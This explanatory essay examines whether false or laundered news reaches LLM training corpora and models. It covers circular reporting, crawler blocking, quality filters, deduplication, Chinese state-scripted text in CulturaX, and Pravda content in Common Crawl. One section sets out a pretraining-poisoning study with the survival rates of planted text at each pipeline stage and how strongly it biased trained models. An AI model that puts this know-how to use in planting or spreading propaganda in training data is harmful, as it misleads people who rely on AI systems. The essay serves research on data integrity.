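A reader who only suspects copying should be almost as cautious as one who knows of it. Suppose a newspaper reports cracks with probability 0.5 if they exist and 0.1 if they don't, and the reader initially considers copying and independent reporting equally likely. Three independent newspapers would all report nonexistent cracks once in a thousand cases, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. One newspaper followed by two copyists would do so once in ten. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of seeing three reports is 0.3125 if the cracks exist and 0.0505 if they don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of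 about 6.2. A reader who starts at 5 percent should therefore end up at about 25 percent, far closer to the 21 percent for certain copying than to the 87 percent for certain independence. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning applies generally, because three matching reports of an initially unlikely claim are often a sign of copying.

A careful reader should count copies this way. Training experiments are needed to find out whether copies in a training corpus influence a language model.

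### News sites that pass rumours along

The journalist Craig Silverman found that the news sites he studied often copied stories without checking them. His report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2015), draws on a database of more than 100 rumours that circulated online between August and December 2014, and on over 1,500 news articles about them. He also interviewed journalists and used social media shares to compare the reach of rumours with that of articles debunking them.

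Many sites did little or no checking. They linked to another outlet's report, which often linked to yet another, and when Silverman followed the links back, he frequently found a social media post or a thinly sourced claim. Unlike in the Soviet case, the attribution was still there, so anyone could have traced the story to its source. But a link to a known news site looks enough like evidence that few people would bother.

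Headlines made the problem worse. Many sites declared a rumour true in the headline of an article that treated it as unverified. Others hedged with "reportedly" or phrased the claim as a question, but Silverman cites research in which such wording still left readers misinformed.

He also found that sites were "inconsistent at best" at following up the rumours they had covered. A rumour attracts the most visitors when it is new, and a writer who has spent a few minutes rewriting someone else's report has little reason to care how the story turns out. The first version can then stay online with no sign that it was wrong. Debunking articles published elsewhere may not reach as many people. A fake news site's story that Ebola had led to the quarantine of a Texas town collected more than 130,000 likes and shares on Facebook, while five articles debunking it collected about a third as many in total.

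Silverman's sample shows that many matching reports can appear within hours without anybody planning it. But the sample consisted of online rumours, which are the stories most likely to spread without checking, so it does not show what share of ordinary news is copied. Newsroom habits may also have changed since 2014.

### True articles that support false claims

A newspaper's reputation can also make a misleading claim more credible even when the newspaper has made no factual mistake. In November 2022 the Washington Post published an article headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". That was true, but it did not mean that the vaccines had failed. If 800 of 1,000 people are vaccinated, and the disease kills 1 percent of the vaccinated and 3 percent of the rest, then eight vaccinated and six unvaccinated people die. Most of the dead are vaccinated, even though vaccination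 cuts the risk of death by two-thirds. The Post later changed the headline.

*Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) uses this article as an illustration and then measures how common the pattern is. Researchers often track misinformation by listing unreliable websites and counting how many people visit them or share their articles, a method that would leave out the Post.

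The team started with more than 1.6 million American Twitter users whom earlier work had matched to voter records. It collected the news links they shared between May 2018 and November 2021 and kept those that at least 20 people had shared, about 420,000 links from some 2,400 websites. It used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, to identify outlets that regularly publish false content. The researchers then looked for mainstream articles whose sharers had also shared articles from those outlets, and adjusted for each article's popularity. Mainstream articles in the top 1 percent by this measure formed the "co-shared" group. The control group came from the same mainstream outlets but excluded anything in the top 5 percent.

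Next they used software to reduce sentences to short statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people", which they call narratives. They collected the narratives that recurred in the unreliable outlets' articles, added those from claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and counted how often these narratives appeared in the mainstream articles.

Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 such narratives, or 2.2 percent of all the narratives in an article, compared with 0.58, or 1.3 percent, in the control group. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the politics of each article's audience, which they needed to do because right-leaning articles were more likely to contain these narratives. After this adjustment, the odds that a co-shared article contained one were about 1.24 times those of a control article. The researchers also ran 18 comparisons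 using different sets of outlets and narratives, and 17 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

An odds ratio of 1.24 is modest, and the measure is crude. The software assigned the narrative label "russian hack dnc" both to a sentence reporting the Mueller inquiry's finding that Russians had hacked the Democratic National Committee and to one introducing arguments against that finding. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't be judged true or false in isolation, and they treat the 0.58 in the control group as background noise. Co-sharing also doesn't show why people shared an article, and some may have posted it to argue with it.

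The team's case studies illustrate how the borrowing works. The Hill ran the headline "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". The article correctly explained that vaccinated people could still catch and transmit the virus, but the headline suggested that they were the main cause of its spread. One user who shared an article of this kind added, in capitals, that this was literally the headline.

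Checking The Hill's article sentence by sentence would reveal nothing to remove, and a blocklist of unreliable websites would not exclude it. The false conclusion came from what the headline left out and what users wrote above the link. Deleting the article would also delete its statement that health experts were encouraging more people to get vaccinated.

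## Do crawling and filtering keep false news out of training data?

Crawling and filtering exclude most of the web from a training corpus, but they rarely exclude a page because it is false. The software selects pages based on the publisher's permission, the page's layout, language and style, and whether it duplicates another page. It can remove a false story for any of these reasons, but it would usually remove a true story with the same layout and style too.

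### Which sites keep AI crawlers out

Most news sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers the owner wants to keep out and the pages they should not visit. Crawlers identify themselves by name, for example GPTBot for OpenAI and CCBot for Common Crawl, but their operators can choose whether to follow the file.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared how reputable and unreliable sites use these files in *Is Misinformation More Open?*. They took 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites for accuracy and political leaning, and searched each site's file for 63 crawlers and other programs connected with AI. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones and 9.1 percent of the misinformation ones blocked at least one of these programs from the whole site. Sites without a file are usually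 open to everyone, and the shares fall to about 58 and 7 percent when all working sites are counted.

The gap is recent. Copies of the files in the Internet Archive show that 23 percent of reputable sites had such a rule in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. The share reached 50 percent by January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites with such a rule rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

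In May 2025, about 48 percent of reputable sites and 3 percent of misinformation sites excluded Common Crawl's crawler. As a rough calculation, applying these rates to the sites with valid files would remove some 1,500 of 3,179 reputable sites and 15 of 493 misinformation sites, raising the misinformation sites' share from 13 to 23 percent. The true share in any corpus could be very different, because the sample doesn't represent the whole web and the calculation counts sites instead of pages.

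Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obeyed the files, although they cite earlier research in which the major AI crawlers generally did. They did test which sites refuse requests outright. When they sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent. The two groups therefore differ much less in what they enforce than in what they request in the files. The study also relies on the judgement of a single organisation, which mostly covers English-language media, to classify the sites.

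Blocking crawlers doesn't necessarily keep a publisher's text away from AI companies. Some companies license articles directly from publishers, and other websites republish news. A block added in 2024 doesn't affect pages that a crawler saved earlier. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus built from Common Crawl archives dating from 2008 to early 2023, before most of these blocks existed.

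Even when a newspaper's block on crawlers works, it keeps out accurate reports and fact-checks as well as fabricated articles. Reputable outlets probably publish many more accurate reports than fabrications, so losing the accurate material is likely to outweigh the benefit of excluding the fabrications.

### What the crawler fetches

Even with permission, a crawler can't fetch everything. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) examines how Common Crawl, where Ostendorff works, divides its crawling among hosts (roughly, websites). Common Crawl's crawler favours well-connected sites.

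Ostendorff scored about three million pages with ten classifiers of the kind that developers use to select training text. Roughly half of the variation in scores was between hosts, so a few pages from a site helped predict how the rest would score. Yet Common Crawl's coverage of a host was almost unrelated to the share of high-quality pages on it (correlation −0.08). Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each host and crawling further where they score well. In his simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth.

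He uses "quality" to mean a page's predicted usefulness for training, and he says this is only a proxy. A crawler that followed his proposal would collect better text, but it could also collect more pages from a well-written site that launders false news. DC Weekly, which carried the Cartier story, consisted largely of rewritten professional journalism and might well have passed a check based on three sample pages. A fabricated article in a newspaper would also benefit from the high scores of the well-written pages around it.

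### Lists of unreliable sites

After the crawl, a developer can drop whole domains. RefinedWeb's developers blocked web addresses only to remove adult content. They also avoided machine-learned filters, except to identify languages, because they worried that such filters would add biases.

A developer who wanted to exclude unreliable news could start from existing lists. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is an open list of 2,672 domains in categories such as fake, conspiracy and satire. A larger dataset combines ratings of 11,520 news domains from six expert sources. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) used those ratings alongside monthly maps of the web built from Common Crawl, each with at least 45 million domains. The experts had therefore rated at most about one domain in 4,000. Most of the unrated domains are not news sites, but they would include a site that somebody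 set up last month to make a fabricated story look legitimate.

Software can estimate the missing ratings, though not very reliably. Kondrup and colleagues used links, page text and changes over time to predict the experts' scores, which run from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.107. They also trained a model to classify domains as credible or not, and it was right 85 percent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how well the model would classify news sites, because nearly all of the labelled domains came from collections made for detecting phishing.

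Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, identified unreliable news sites using the fact that people who share one on Telegram, a messaging app, tend to share others. Their best model sorted domains into reliable, questionable and unreliable with 63 percent accuracy, compared with 36 percent for random guessing. It recognised 101 of the 171 unreliable domains in the test. The researchers note that low-reliability sites are getting better at imitating credible journalism, which makes them harder to judge by their text.

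Even a perfect list would miss a fabrication in a reliable outlet, because a domain rating describes what an outlet usually publishes. Suppose a collection contains a million articles from reliable outlets, one in a thousand of them fabricated, and 20,000 articles from unreliable outlets, a quarter of them false. Dropping the unreliable outlets removes 5,000 false articles and 15,000 others. The 1,000 fabrications in reliable outlets all stay, and they carry trusted names. Dropping every outlet that has ever printed a fabrication would remove Der Spiegel, The Guardian and The New York Times. A developer could instead keep every page and label its source, but the model would then have to learn how much to rely on each one.

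### What quality filters measure

Many developers now filter crawled pages with a small program called a classifier. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, describes the usual method. The developers train the classifier to distinguish reference texts that they consider good from a sample of ordinary crawled pages. It then estimates the probability that each page belongs with the reference texts, and the developers keep the pages that score above a cutoff.

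Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would give to a page *x* as

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a page among the reference texts and p_web(x) the probability of finding it in the ordinary crawl. (They use different subscripts.) A page that is nine times as likely among the reference texts gets 9/10, or 0.9. Whether the page is true does not enter the formula. It can affect the score only if false pages differ from true ones in ways the classifier can detect, such as their vocabulary or style.

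The one direct test on news found no such difference. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for its 2020 language model, GPT-3. Their reference texts were Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. The largest sources of those web pages were the BBC, The Guardian, The Washington Post and The New York Times, so the filter learned to score text highly if it resembled mainstream news.

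The researchers then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). The distributions may still differ, but with this many articles, that p-value corresponds to a gap of only about two percentage points. Nearly the same share of both groups would therefore have passed at any cutoff a developer chose.

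The ratings applied to whole outlets, so the test did not compare true articles with false ones. Low-rated outlets also print accurate stories, which would have made any difference between true and false articles harder to detect.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the filter gave higher scores to long, impersonal articles about politics. Among opinion articles from American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. Many fabricated political stories are also long and impersonal.

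Developers have since moved to other classifiers. Nobody seems to have repeated the news test on the classifiers used for FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or Dolma 3 (the corpus behind Olmo 3), so it is unclear whether they do any better. *Data Caricatures* (2025) rebuilt two other filters of the GPT-3 type, but used them to study how corpora represent African American Language.

The closest thing to a retest is *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), which tested the effect of style. A language model rewrote 100,000 web documents to look like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change the presentation but keep the information. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two derived from Nemotron-CC, another large web corpus, all gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates educational value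 from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5 and just over 7 percent of the documents failed a cutoff of 3 in their original form but passed when rewritten.

The rewriting model may have changed some of the content by mistake, and nobody checked whether any of the documents were true. Still, the experiment shows that a change of style can get a page past the filter. In different experiments, Nait Saada and colleagues similarly found that the "quality" such classifiers measure is close to similarity of style or subject. They also found that filtering with these classifiers improves a model's results on standard tests, which explains why the method is popular.

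What gets filtered out also depends on which classifier a developer chooses. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the top 1,000 domains favoured by a FineWeb-Edu classifier with those favoured by a DCLM-based one, and found only 368 on both lists. An article that one developer's filter rejects could easily pass another's.

At least one recent filter is designed to assess factual accuracy. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) used a small language model to rate 322 million documents from an educational web corpus for accuracy, engagement and structure, and kept only those that scored above the median on all three, about 16 percent. A filter like this might catch a page that contradicts a textbook, but fabricated news would be much harder to catch, because a model can't tell from the text of something like the Port Ellery article whether inspectors ever visited the bridge.

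### Copies and rewrites

Deduplication is the only stage that deals with the repetition that circular reporting depends on. To find near-copies, the software usually breaks each document into short, overlapping sequences of words. It then measures the similarity of two documents by dividing the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both.

The sentence "Safety inspectors found cracks in the new harbour bridge at Port Ellery" contains ten three-word sequences. If another website adds "on Tuesday" at the end, its version has twelve, including the original ten, so the similarity is 10/12, or 0.83. If a reporter instead writes "Cracks have appeared in Port Ellery's new harbour bridge, according to safety inspectors", that sentence has eleven sequences and shares only "new harbour bridge" with the original. The two sentences contain twenty different sequences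 between them, so the similarity is 1/20, or 0.05.

Software that removes anything scoring above 0.8 would delete the first copy and keep the rewrite, although both make the same claim and rely on the same source. Real systems compare whole documents and often use longer sequences, which makes a rewrite look even less like the original. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the software would start deleting separate articles that share standard phrases or long quotations well before it caught thorough rewrites.

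Deduplication therefore catches the copies that readers could often recognise for themselves and leaves the rewrites that look independent.

The forty verbatim copies of the agency text still matter, because only one has to get through. If each had a 10 percent chance of surviving the crawl and the filters, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 percent. The chances aren't independent, since a quality filter will give the same text a similar score wherever it appears. But the websites differ in their robots.txt rules, their layout and how often crawlers visit them, so mass republication still makes it more likely that the story is in the corpus at all, even if deduplication later reduces the copies to one.

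### How much planted text gets through

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a method they call HalfLife to measure what happens to planted text at each stage of one pipeline (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). They studied reader comments, not news articles. To avoid harming any website, they added the text only to saved copies of pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive, then ran those pages through the tools used for Dolma 3.

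| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5 percent, and all five multiply to about 0.13 percent. If someone had posted the planted text as a comment on every crawled page that carries comments, about one crawled page in 750 would have ended up in the corpus with that text. Deduplication did not change the result.

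Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because the 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages and Wikipedia's figure is a share of finished documents. No real campaign would reach every page, and fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had forms that let people comment without an account. The estimate also covers only one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

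Whether a page passed the filters depended mostly on the content around the comment. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2 percent passed, close to the 5.5 percent for pages with planted ones. Repeatedly revising the planted text to suit the filters did not significantly increase its chance of getting through. One page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score almost 300 times the cutoff for its topic.

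The 5.5 percent figure could be much too low or too high for a news article. Extraction software is designed mainly to keep a page's main text, which here is the article, and the article's length and style affect whether the page passes the filters. The comment results still matter for news sites because a false comment below an accurate article can enter a corpus under the newspaper's domain.

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages and found no text advertisements. This is because the usual advertising systems load their content only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. Sponsored articles, which the study excluded, appear in the page as ordinary text, so this accidental protection would not have applied to the Cartier story in The Nation.

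Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by having a model paraphrase pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 percent of the documents, while fluent claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. A false news story is also fluent prose, so rephrasing would probably preserve its claim in many cases while removing wording that could have linked it to other copies.

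The team also tested whether planted text changes a model. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on web text containing small amounts of material favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

For the largest model, the figure was 52.5 percent without planted text, 63.7 percent when planted text made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens, and 71.5 percent when it made up 0.1 percent. Most of the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, using data with no planted text. The figures then fell to 53.6 and 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a clean model. In those runs, the planted text was formatted as a conversation between a user and an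 assistant. When the planted text didn't have user and assistant labels, and so was more like ordinary web prose, the largest model showed no lasting effect even at the highest rate.

Even 0.001 percent is a lot of text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that rate amounts to some 520,000 tokens, all drawn from 40 short texts, each of which must have appeared a few hundred times. A news story that survives deduplication in two or three versions would have far less weight. A preference between carmakers also differs from a belief that an event took place.

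### One story in three places

Suppose the regional newspaper that printed the Port Ellery story excludes Common Crawl's crawler. A national news portal republishes the newspaper's articles in full under a syndication agreement, and its robots.txt file has no rules about AI. A third site, which allows every crawler, rewrites the story under an invented byline.

| Stage | Newspaper | Syndication partner | Open site |
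|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| List of unreliable domains | Not reached | Passes as a reputable outlet | Passes if nobody has rated it |
| Quality classifier | Not reached | Probably passes | Passes if the rewrite reads well |
| Deduplication | Not reached | No near-copy to match | Worded differently, so it stays |
| Likely result | Absent | In the corpus | In the corpus |

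The corpus then contains two documents that report the cracks and appear to be independent. One may still carry the newspaper's name, because syndicated articles often credit the original publisher.

Without the block, the crawler would have collected all three pages. The newspaper's article and the portal's copy would have been nearly identical, so deduplication would have removed one of them and again left two documents. The block therefore didn't reduce the number of false documents.

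Blocking the crawler could make a difference once the newspaper withdraws the story, because a retraction notice that replaces the article would be on the one site the crawler can't visit. The portal's copy stays up unless somebody there acts on the retraction, and the operator of the open site has no reason to act on it. A developer who licensed the newspaper's articles directly might receive the notice if the agreement covered changes made after publication.

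## Has laundered news been found in training corpora and models?

Researchers have found planted news text in a training corpus and have got commercial models to reproduce some of it. The most thorough evidence concerns Chinese state-coordinated media, whose content is often accurate. This evidence is much less informative about fabricated stories in outlets such as Der Spiegel or The Guardian.

### Scripted articles in a Chinese corpus

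China's central government sometimes writes an article and directs newspapers to print it. Commercial papers carry these articles too, not only party papers, so readers may take them for the paper's own reporting. Members of Waight and colleagues' team had previously identified about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably came from these government texts. For the first of their six studies, the team added nearly 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and carries approved news. They then searched for both sets in the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl.

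A crawled page often contains advertisements and pieces of other articles, so the team could not insist on exact copies. They broke every document into overlapping five-word sequences and compared documents by cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

Suppose a scripted article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900, and they share 120. Their similarity is 120 / √(400 × 900) = 0.2, which was the team's threshold for a match. A page can therefore match if it reproduces about a third of an article among other material. Deduplication would not remove such a page, because the measure that deduplication software usually uses puts the similarity of these two documents at only 120/1,180, or about 0.1.

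Two research assistants checked whether matches at this level indicated copying. One judged that 85.6 percent of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 showed copying from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 94.8 percent did. Both found more copying at higher scores.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. The rate was close to this average for pages about football or the weather, but ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, depending on the keyword. A model trained on this corpus will therefore get a good deal of its material about Chinese politics from text that overlaps with the government's own.

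For comparison, Waight and colleagues ran the same search with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles and matched 0.13 percent of the corpus, about a twelfth as much.

### Official text on unofficial sites

Only 12.2 percent of the matched documents came from a known government domain or from one of the 3,383 Chinese news sites on the team's list, compared with 7.64 percent of the Chinese corpus as a whole. The ten domains with the most matches included several state-owned news sites, but also the sites of a biotechnology company (1,892 matches) and a machinery manufacturer (1,571), and a site for reading fiction (1,598).

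The 12 percent figure is the study's best evidence of laundering. Most of the government's wording reached the corpus through sites with no obvious connection to the government, so a developer could not have identified the source from the web address and removed or labelled those pages. Blocking every domain on the team's list would have left roughly 2.7 million of the 3.1 million matches in place.

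The figure doesn't show that anyone deliberately hid the source. The team's list of official and news sites is incomplete, so the true share is probably higher than 12 percent. A company that reposts an article from Xinhua, the state news agency, might also credit Xinhua, and a count of domains can't detect that. Most matches were partial overlaps rather than reprints. Waight and colleagues think the scripted language more often got into the data because standard official phrases had spread across the Chinese internet, and less often because crawlers collected newspapers that had to carry the scripts. Someone who writes a company notice in the approved language may never have seen a particular scripted article.

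However the text got there, it is no longer attributed to the institution that wrote it, so a model trained on the machinery company's page is unlikely to learn that the government was the source.

### What commercial models can recite

The makers of ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They used a statistical method to pick the thousand 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of the Chinese corpus. They then gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real ending.

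An answer counted as memorised if its normalised edit distance from the real ending was below 0.4. This distance is the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. If the longer text had 20 characters, for example, an answer could need up to seven changes and still count. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which was at least as high as the rates for a comparison set of common phrases from other Chinese web pages. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the models' rates fell by about half.

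Political slogans complicate this test, since a model might complete a stock phrase about "socialism with Chinese characteristics" because there is only one way to finish it. To check, the team searched a sample of the corpus for every continuation of each opening. It found a single continuation for 44 percent of the ordinary phrases but only 6.5 percent of the state phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The check was imperfect because it counted only exact wording.

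But a model could have learned a slogan from anywhere, so the team also tested longer passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half. The models succeeded in 50 of some 32,500 attempts, or about one in 650, across 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus accounted for 26 of the successes and Claude 3 Sonnet for one.

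Some of these passages are formulaic, such as Xi's messages of condolence to foreign leaders, which a model could partly reconstruct from their pattern. Others are more specific. For example, three models completed a May 2015 report that the central bank had cut its one-year lending rate by a quarter of a point to 5.1 percent. That report is accurate, so a model that can recite state-coordinated media has not necessarily memorised anything false.

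Completion tests have another weakness. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that a model still completed after researchers had filtered matching text out of its training data. One was a table of contents listing numbered articles, whose pattern made the continuation predictable. A distinctive news paragraph is much harder to reconstruct this way, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on any single completion.

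### Further training on scripted news

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested whether scripted news changes a model's answers. They continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. One copy was trained on scripted news, a second on other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched by broad topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages with the state-coordinated material removed. They then trained every version to follow instructions, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China.

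GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a copy of Llama 2 that had not received the extra Chinese training, and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the training had made no difference. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect than scripted news too, so the subject matter and the use of Chinese don't fully explain the result.

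One of the questions was whether China is an autocracy. The answer from both the original model and the one trained on web pages was yes. After 64,000 examples, the answer from the model trained on scripted news was that China was a democratic country.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese. English answers changed less. The team found the same overall pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

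The experiment exaggerates a commercial model's exposure to scripted news in at least two ways. The scripted news was the last Chinese text in the model's training, and Waight and colleagues note that later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones. It was also not mixed with other text, whereas matched documents made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Instruction training in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect. The win rate also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The experiment shows that text of this kind can shift a model's answers, but the size of the shift in ChatGPT or Claude is unknown.

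### The same question in two languages

If a model draws more heavily on Chinese text when prompted in Chinese, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this on commercial models. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

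The team extended the test to other systems, using language models as judges. The gap was bigger in the larger models, at 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus against 68.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 84.0 for GPT-4o against 72.6 for GPT-3.5. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced their own questions with ones that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the gap remained.

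These comparisons can't isolate state media as the cause. People who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to state media, and a model would learn that too. Censorship also removes criticism from the web, which leaves the remaining text more favorable even if nobody plants anything. The third study helps a little, because scripted news had more effect than the other Chinese text.

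For the sixth study, the team looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language, so that local media would probably supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press was, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest media, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical.

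The correlation across 37 countries could have other causes, since countries with a controlled press differ from the rest in many ways. One possible cause is that models are simply more positive in certain languages. The team ruled this out by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear.

Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive and that each result could have a more innocent explanation. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together. This seems reasonable for the direction of the effect. The missing experiment would involve training two copies of a large commercial model, one with the state-coordinated text and one without, which only a handful of companies could afford.

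Most of the audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer ones when the paper came out. The newer models completed the state phrases at substantially higher rates, though this may partly reflect their size, because larger models memorise more text of all kinds. They were also still more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89.

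### Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, a smaller investigation published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for particular websites in Common Crawl and then tested whether a model could reproduce their text. It started with the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to crawl.

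The investigators tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| An RT article on biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures from 2023 | Almost word for word |
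| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without the article text | Nothing reproduced |
| A press release from CGTN | The full text | Almost word for word |

The Pravda result concerns only the archive. Meta's model has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab expects the 40,000 pages to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Whether they do depends on how many of the pages get through developers' filters and how much other text covers the same subjects. The 40,000 pages would make up 0.002 percent of a single crawl of 2 billion pages.

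RT is a Russian state broadcaster, and its January 2023 article repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Reliable Russian News belonged to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. The model could reproduce one RT article but apparently nothing from the operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. This suggests that repetition of a text matters more than the size of the site, since a model has more chances to memorise an article captured 17 times than any of thousands captured once. But many pipelines would have merged the 17 captures into one. Copies of the article on other websites, which DFRLab did not count, may have contributed more.

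DFRLab takes the failure with Reliable Russian News as a sign that a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model was trained on it. That is true, and Meta's filters may well have removed the pages, but the test can't show that they did, because models recite only a little of what they train on. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1 percent for one model with 6 billion weights. If a model could recite 1 percent of its training articles, a researcher who tried 20 of them would have an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of finding nothing. A model with 405 billion weights should recite more, but finding nothing would still be weak evidence that the articles were absent.

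Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media on sites that look independent. Its articles load only when a browser runs the page's code, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the articles' text. Press releases on the same network load as ordinary text. Llama could recite one from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about a documentary on the Iraq War. It could also recite the phone numbers and addresses of companies in other releases. The contrast suggests that how a site loads its articles can determine whether propaganda reaches a corpus. The comparison is imperfect because the CGTN release also ran on PR Newswire, a distribution service, and Llama could have learned it from there.

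All the evidence for memorisation comes from one RT article, one CGTN press release and a few contact details. DFRLab does not say how many Reliable Russian News articles it tried, so its results can't be turned into a rate. The investigators also tested only recitation and did not check whether Llama would endorse the biolabs claim in answer to an ordinary question.

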